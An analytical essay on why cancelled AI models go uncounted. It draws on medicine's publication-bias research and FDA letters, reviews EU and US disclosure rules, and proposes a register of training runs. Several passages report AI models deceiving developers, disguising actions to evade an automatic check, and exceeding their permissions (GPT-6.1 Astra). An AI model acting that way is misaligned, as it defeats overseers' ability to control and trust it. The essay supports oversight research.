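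If a company cancels a finished model that had a planned launch, a 30% to 50% chance that both the cancellation and its true reason come out within a few years seems plausible. If we start from even odds that three such cancellations happened, hearing of none would lower that chance to between 11% and 26%. It would stay higher if all three were at the same company. For a training run that a company gave up at the planning stage, even a 10% chance of disclosure may be too high an estimate, so years of silence would barely change the odds.

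## How did medicine count the trials and drugs that never reached the public?

A 30% to 50% chance of disclosure is only a guess, because nobody outside the AI companies has a complete list to compare with the public record. Medical researchers had the same problem until some gained access to drug regulators' files, which cover trials and applications that companies never made public. They could then measure how misleading the public record had been.

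### The file drawer problem

*The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, describes an extreme case in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck, while the other 95%, which found nothing, sit in researchers' file drawers. The 5% comes from the convention that a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time.

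Rosenthal could not open the drawers, but he could work out how full they would have to be to overturn a published finding. Each study gets a score, z, for how far its result lies from zero compared with what chance would normally produce. Suppose that k published studies have scores adding up to Σz, and that the hidden studies average zero. The combined result stops being significant once the number of hidden studies reaches

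N = (Σz)² / 2.706 − k

The combined finding of ten published studies with a score of 2 each would hold up against about 138 hidden studies, but in the extreme case there would be 190 hidden studies for every ten published. The formula also makes the published finding look slightly stronger than it is, because it assumes that the hidden studies average zero. They would average slightly below zero once the lucky ones had been published. The reader also still has to guess how many hidden studies there are.

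### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Rosenthal later co-wrote a study that helped to count them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support a new drug, and must later report the results using methods it fixed in advance. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched for matching articles and wrote to the companies when they found none.

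Searches found no published report of 23 of the 74 trials (31%). The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that suggested the drug had worked, and only 3 were reported as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials.

| Trials | Positive | Share |
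|---|---|---|
| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 38 of 74 | 51% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 37 of 51 | 73% |
| Published trials, as the journals presented them | 48 of 51 | 94% |

The selection formula explains the rise from 51% to 73%, because 97% of the positive trials were published but only 39% of the others were. The rise from 73% to 94% is about as large, but it comes from the 11 articles that made a trial look better than it was, not from missing trials.

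Those articles would also have made Manski's worst-case bounds wrong. Someone who knew that there were 74 trials, but had read only the journal articles, would have calculated that between 65% and 96% were positive. The true figure lies outside that range, because the bounds allow for unpublished trials but assume that the published results are correct.

The drugs worked better than a placebo even when Turner and colleagues included the unpublished trials, but the average benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than it was. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them.

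The count also depends on what qualifies as published. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found only nine that were completely unpublished. Another 23 had no article of their own but appeared in papers that combined several trials. Few of those papers addressed the original question of whether the drug beat a placebo, so a doctor would have learned little from them about the trials that failed.

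### What companies said when the FDA refused a drug

All these antidepressants eventually won approval. When the FDA turns down an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so patients and investors had to rely on the company's account.

Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, had access to the letters. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of them, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 letters (18%), and for another 13 (21%) the press release matched nothing in the letter. In these 24 cases (39%), the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press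 release.

The letters contained 687 separate statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14%). Thirty-two letters called for a new clinical trial, and press releases mentioned this for 19 of them. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company said so publicly.

Karst and Torrente (2015), who write for a blog on drug law, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the FDA researchers had not shown which of the 687 statements were material. A company that left out ten trivial defects and announced the serious one would look very secretive by this measure. Karst and Torrente also suspected the FDA of building a case for publishing the letters. Their objection about materiality weakens the 14% figure but hardly affects the findings on deaths and new trials, because those would matter to almost any patient or investor.

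Drug companies seem to have hidden safety reasons about as often as other reasons. Their press releases matched 15% of the FDA's statements about safety, 16% of those about efficacy and 12% of the rest. If AI companies behaved similarly, safety's share of the known cancellations would be roughly right. But AI companies have more freedom to choose which reason they give, because they are explaining their own decisions rather than the FDA's refusal.

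Companies disclose even less about earlier setbacks. The FDA can refuse to review an application if it is too incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 such refusals and found that companies had disclosed 16 of them, and 5% of the reasons. Even for drugs with a new active ingredient, they disclosed 35%. Companies with shares traded in the US disclosed 14 of their 42 refusals. Private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and that company was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic similarly disclosed a training delay in its share prospectus.

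### The FDA starts publishing its letters, then stops

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but companies replied that this would illegally expose confidential information, according to *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015). In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of them, citing Lurie's findings. But every letter in this first batch concerned a drug that the agency had since approved. A study of this batch alone would have suggested that companies always overcome a refusal, which is survivorship bias again. The law firm King & Spalding suspected, in *FDA publishes more than 200 complete response letters*, that the FDA had already made these letters public when it approved the drugs.

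In September 2025 the FDA released a second, more useful batch of 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. The public had never had access to letters of this kind (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*).

The promise was agency policy, which the FDA could reverse, and it lasted about seven months. In April 2026 the FDA paused the prompt releases after a challenge from the law firm Covington & Burling, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The disclosures appeared to be on hold in November as well, and the commissioner who introduced them had left by then (Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

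According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, Health Canada considered 272 new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257. Companies withdrew most of the others after Health Canada found problems with their data, but the regulator generally published few or no details. Outsiders can calculate that 5.5% of the drugs were not approved, but they cannot tell how many of those were unsafe.

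### Why register a trial before it begins?

A register gives a reliable count of trials only if researchers must enter each one before they know its result. Otherwise they could leave out the failures, and the register would still look complete. *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* explains that the FDA's files are useful because the agency learns of trials before companies conduct them, when nobody can yet select them by result. A public register gives everyone this kind of advance record. If it lists 100 trials and 60 have reported results, readers can see which 40 have not.

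The US opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Researchers must now register these trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

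Many trial sponsors do not comply with the legal requirement to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials with results due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. Late registration is common too. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that researchers had registered 95% of the trials it examined, but only 56% before the trials began.

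Weak enforcement is one likely reason sponsors fail to report results. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day, but McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices since 2013 and had imposed no fines. Still, anyone can look up who has failed to report. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, ranked sponsors by their reporting record and built a website to keep the audit up to date.

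The distortion has shrunk since these rules came in. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so a single company can be responsible for much of what goes unpublished.

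The researchers think the new rules played a major role, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them. Registration also doesn't always help. Among published trials of new cancer drugs, registered trials were just as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*. This may be because companies had registered early the trials they expected to go well.

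### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

A drug company needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee's approval before it can run a trial, and the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug. By the time a drug fails, several outside bodies usually have records of it. An AI company can train a large model, test it and abandon it without involving any such body.

How many abandoned projects a record captures depends heavily on how early it begins. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* followed 945 drug trials that one ethics committee had approved. Researchers never started 117 of them and stopped another 108 early. Only 27% of the 945 were on ClinicalTrials.gov, so anyone relying on that register would have missed most of them. An AI register that began when a company submitted a model for release would miss nearly every abandoned training run. To include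 those runs, it would have to begin with the training plan, as some proposals for AI registers suggest.

Medicine's records also have gaps at the early stages. The US requirement to report results excludes Phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests in people, and companies drop many drugs in the laboratory before that. Medicine's figures are therefore most comparable to those for AI models that were close to launch, and are of little use for counting the models that nobody proposed.

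AI models also change continuously, while a drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout a trial. Drugs do have versions, but an outside body, the FDA, decides which ones to approve separately. Turner and colleagues therefore counted the ordinary and slow-release forms of the antidepressant venlafaxine as two drugs. AI companies decide for themselves what counts as one model, so a company could relabel a failed launch candidate as an experiment.

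The letters that Lurie and colleagues studied contained about 11 statements each, and 48% of the letters cited problems with both safety and efficacy. Even with these mixed reasons, the researchers could check which ones the companies had left out of their announcements, because the FDA had written them all down at the time. An AI company could keep a similar list whenever it cancels a model. Comparing the list with the company's announcement would show whether the announcement was misleading, but not whether the company would have released the model without the safety problem. That question hardly matters for drugs, because the FDA's refusal keeps a drug off the market whatever the company wanted.

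The size of the distortion in medicine can't be used to correct the AI record, because the two records may not be biased in the same direction. A failed drug trial is almost always bad news for the company that paid for it, whereas withholding a model can be good publicity.

One of medicine's methods, publishing totals from confidential records, should transfer fairly well to AI. Lurie and Chahal took their figures from letters that were still confidential, and Chahal and colleagues removed the details that would have identified any company or drug. An outside body with access to AI companies' decisions could publish how many models the companies had cancelled and how often safety was among the reasons. But there are so few frontier developers that readers could much more easily guess which company had cancelled a model.

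## What do current AI disclosure rules reveal about models that never launch?

No AI law now in force in the European Union or California requires a company to report that it has cancelled a model, or to explain why. Some laws require reports that may cover the period before a cancellation, so a regulator might learn that a company is planning a large training run, or is using a new model internally, and then never hear what happened to the model.

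### Plans for large training runs

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to recording models before anyone knows how they will turn out. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, requires developers to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk".

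The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate the total computation before they start the main pretraining run, since they allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission. The notice should therefore arrive around the start of training, long before anyone can test the finished model.

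The notice contains little more than the developer's estimate, given to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10²⁵), and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. Only a developer that disputes the classification has to say more. It should then provide what it knows about what the model can do, including any forecasts of the model's test scores. Those forecasts would help anyone studying whether companies drop runs because they expect bad results.

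These notices record projects before their outcomes are known, as a clinical trial register does. Suppose the Commission receives 12 notices in one year, and 9 of the models are on sale 18 months later. The other three may be late, in internal use or cancelled. The Commission would know how many models to ask about, a number no outsider knows today. But Article 52 doesn't require a company to send a second notice when it drops a model. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but it need not include what happened to each one.

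It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a model that its developer never intends to sell. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A company training a model purely for its own researchers could argue that it has no duty to notify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a broader reading, because it says developers must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk".

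The guidelines narrow the gap a little by treating a model as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 to write software and generate training data, which may or may not count as essential. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

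Another difficulty is what counts as one model. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. This prevents a renamed project from being counted twice, but it can hide a cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra probably share a base model. If so, the Commission would count them as a single launched model. If a cancelled project had its own pretraining run, as Meta's Behemoth presumably did, the Commission would have a notice for a model that never launched.

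The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, including companies' plans for the next six months. If a run appeared in one report but not the next, the government would have learned that plans had changed, but not why. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalized the proposal.

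### Models in internal use

The main American rules now come from the states. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The law defines a catastrophe, much as Anthropic's compliance framework does, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

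Officials could learn from these summaries that an unreleased model exists and that its developer considers it dangerous. However, a company that abandons a model before using it internally may have no assessment to summarise. A company that withdraws a model from internal use does not have to report the withdrawal, so officials might notice only that the model was missing from the next summary.

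The public cannot see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law and may be read only by officials who need the information. From 2027 the Office must publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents each year, but it does not have to publish anything similar about the summaries.

Incident reports might reveal some of the events that lead to a pause. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised its actions to get past an automatic check, might have qualified. Developers must describe the incident and state whether it involved internal use, but they don't have to report that they then stopped using the model.

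New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. Officials in two states will then receive much the same information, which the public will still not see.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the California law and the EU's code of practice, covers models that it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The internal cases concern the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but the framework does not specify which models qualify. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable when it continues, but the framework makes no provision for telling outsiders when it decides to stop.

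Anthropic has promised more in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed.

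Anthropic can't always wait for a launch before telling the public about a dangerous model. But it might not have to disclose a model only slightly ahead of its predecessors, as Model 2 was on one index, and it would not have to disclose a model it abandoned before putting it to use. The policy requires Anthropic to explain its decisions to use certain models internally between reports, but it doesn't require Anthropic to explain a decision not to use one.

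Anthropic can redact its reports to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy, or to meet legal obligations. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report, which makes it harder to hide information from its staff.

Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see almost everything and publish their opinion of the risk analysis and the redactions. Their review is a fairly strong check on the models that Anthropic reports, but a weak one on models left out of the report,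 unless the reviewers think to ask about them.

### Launches and cancellations

The duties become much more detailed when a model goes on sale. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

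An evaluation could clearly stop a launch under this rule. But the company's main report on a model is due only by the time the model goes on the market, so if the model never launches, the report never falls due. The report has a section called "Reasons for proceeding", in which the company must justify its judgement of the risks and describe how it made the decision, but it has no section on reasons for stopping.

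Officials could still infer some cancellations from what companies must report under the code. A report on a launched model must describe how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from it. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that poses a higher level of risk than any they already have. An official could compare these plans with the models released later and ask about any differences. The answers would probably remain private, since companies submit their documents through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission.

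Officials have been able to press such questions since August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists their powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company might argue that the Act does not cover a model it never sold, but that argument would be weaker if it had already notified the Commission of the model.

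California likewise requires a public report only when a company deploys a model, which the Legislature defines as making it available to a third party. But Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use.

Under this definition, a restricted release can leave a much better record than a cancelled model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners who used it to repair software, which probably counted as deployment. Part of the model's unusual system card may therefore have been compulsory. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra to no customers, so its cancellation triggered no public report.

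The laws also concern catastrophic risks, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest and exceeded its permissions. Those faults could contribute to a catastrophe, but a company might reasonably decide that they don't amount to a catastrophic risk. Even a law requiring companies to report every launch they stop because of catastrophic risk might therefore not have covered the best-documented safety cancellation so far.

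Audits may bring outsiders closer to such decisions. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law signed in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The government is due to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January 2027.

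An auditor checking whether a company had followed its own rules could find a record of a cancelled model. Such audits are much less useful for counting cancelled models than a requirement that companies list every cancellation, because an auditor normally examines a sample of decisions and may have no reason to include a particular cancellation.

The table compares the rules by the stage at which they apply.

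| Rule | Stage | What it covers | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Planning and training | Estimated computation | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold | European Commission | A list of models, subject to trade secrets |
| EU code of practice | Launch | Risks, tests and reasons for proceeding | By launch | EU AI Office | No automatic right to the full report |
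| California SB 53, transparency report | Launch | Summary of risk assessments and their results | By launch | Public | The report, with redactions |
| California SB 53, internal-use summary | Internal use | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, internal-use summary | Internal use | Summary of catastrophic risk | Quarterly, after the law takes effect in 2027 | State officials | Nothing |
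| Illinois audit law | Any stage the audit reaches | Independent audit | Yearly from 2028 | Outside auditor | Depends on the audit report |
| White House Accord | Any stage the audit reaches | Outside audit | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Outside auditor | Not yet settled |
| US order of 2023, now revoked | Planning and training | Planned runs and safety tests | On an ongoing basis | Federal government | No general right to the reports |
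| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Internal use and after launch | Risks of models within the policy's scope | Every three to six months, with some updates in between | Public | The report, with redactions |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Mainly launch | Risk assessments and safeguards | When a model launches | Regulators and public | System card or similar report |

### Proposals for reporting on internal models

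Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before they begin using a highly advanced model internally. The card would go to selected employees and government agencies, not the general public. The company would first test whether the model was secretly pursuing its own goals, and a dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal use.

The timing is the most useful part of this proposal for studying cancellations. A company would have to describe the model in a card before it knew how internal use would go, so the card would still exist if the company later withdrew the model. The proposal would not help with a run that the company abandoned earlier, unless it had already started preparing the card.

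Stix and colleagues hope governments could offer companies something in return, such as better security or access to energy. That might make companies more willing to cooperate than a rule that only adds paperwork would, but it could also make officials reluctant to press a company whose projects the government supports.

Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures. Their proposal covers models that do privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same models. Companies would report on these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance whenever the privileged use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. For example, a company would state how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to its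 training systems a human expert reviews.

Regular reports of this kind would not depend on a launch, so they would avoid one of the main biases in system cards. But the proposed questions cover models in use, not models a company has dropped. The closest question is what the company plans to do if it observes concerning behaviour. The answer could be compared with what the company later did, though the proposal includes no question about that.

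Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the total number of internal deployments at any one time, but gave this a lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That may be sensible for judging current danger, but the total is one of the most important missing numbers for estimating the influence of evaluations. They expect companies to need an inventory of their internal models to write the reports anyway, so publishing a count should add very little work.

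### A minimal register of training runs

A register with two entries for each large training run could fill much of the gap. The company would file the first when it allocated the chips, before training began, and the second when the run ended, whatever the outcome.

| Opening entry | Closing entry |
|---|---|
| Date and planned amount of computation | Date and amount of computation used |
| Intended use, such as sale, internal work or experiment | Outcome, such as release, restricted access, internal use or abandonment |
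| Expected launch date, if any | Fate of each version the company had intended to launch |
| Forecast of whether the model will cross a safety threshold | Main reason for the outcome, and any other reasons that mattered |
| Identity of any earlier model it builds on | Evaluation results available when the company decided |

The line on intended launches would cover cases like GPT-6.1 Astra. Its opening entry might have been for a base model that later produced a successful product, but the closing entry would still show the cancelled October launch and the reasons for the cancellation. If the base model stayed in use for years, the company would need to update the entry at each cancelled launch instead of waiting until that use ended.

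The EU could introduce something similar with fairly little extra work. Companies already estimate a run's computation and notify the Commission if it exceeds the threshold, so the main addition would be a closing notice. The rule should explicitly cover models intended only for internal use. Otherwise a company could avoid the register by delaying its decision on whether to sell the model.

Even a confidential register could improve public estimates if the regulator published totals without naming the models. In the earlier example of 40 models, outsiders who knew only the total could say that evaluations had stopped between 5% and 22.5% of them. If the regulator also published that 4 of the 10 cancellations were for safety, and the companies' stated reasons were true, outsiders would know that the figure was 10%.

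The register would miss models that a company considered but never allocated chips to. Starting much earlier would require companies to report every idea that a researcher suggested in a meeting. A company could also avoid the register by splitting its work into runs below the threshold, or by calling a launch candidate an experiment. Counting all the computation that goes into a model, as both the EU and California do, would make splitting harder. Catching mislabeled launch candidates would require occasional checks of budgets and launch plans.

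### Would companies lose too much by reporting?

The most obvious problem with disclosing planned runs is that it would show competitors how much a company is investing and when its next model may arrive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even internal computing figures could reveal strategy and make competitors speed up. They suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or other trusted parties and publishing only summaries, in some cases after a short delay.

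The regulator would probably need to delay publishing the register by a year or more. By then the information should have lost much of its commercial value, since the public got something comparable to each of the four best-known withheld models within about a year. The regulator could publish the totals sooner, but it might have to combine several years or leave out small categories to avoid identifying a company.

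Even if companies filed confidentially, a register of the most powerful unreleased models would attract spies, who could use an entry describing a model's hacking ability to decide which weights to steal. The register therefore should not contain technical designs, the location of the weights or detailed test results. The company could keep the results itself and give the regulator a summary and a way to verify later that nobody had altered the originals. California's limits on who may read internal-use summaries are a reasonable precedent.

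Reporting might also discourage restraint. If a company has to explain to officials why it cancelled a model over safety concerns, and lawyers might later obtain the explanation, it may prefer to launch the model with a few extra safeguards. It could also avoid tests that might produce awkward results. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that public disclosure could make companies examine their own practices less closely.

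Requiring a closing entry for every run would help, because a cancellation would then involve no more paperwork than a launch. Lawmakers could also specify that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the European Commission's code already does for serious incidents. That rule would not protect a company that later sold a closely related model with the same faults, and it probably shouldn't.

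Companies might also misstate their reasons to look better. A company could cite safety when it dropped a model for being worse than a competitor's, and a regulator reading only the closing entry could not tell that the reason was false. The opening entry makes such a false claim harder, because a company that had never planned to launch a model could not easily say later that a safety test had stopped the launch.

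Penalties could discourage outright lies, but probably not vague or selective explanations. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that had two real reasons for dropping a model and emphasised the more flattering one might not be breaking this rule.

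Someone would therefore have to inspect a sample of the records. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports alone are difficult to verify, though they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. They cite METR's cross-company assessment as a precedent for outside access, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Someone inspecting cancelled runs would need less access to the models than METR had, but more access to the budgets, launch plans and messages from the weeks before each decision.
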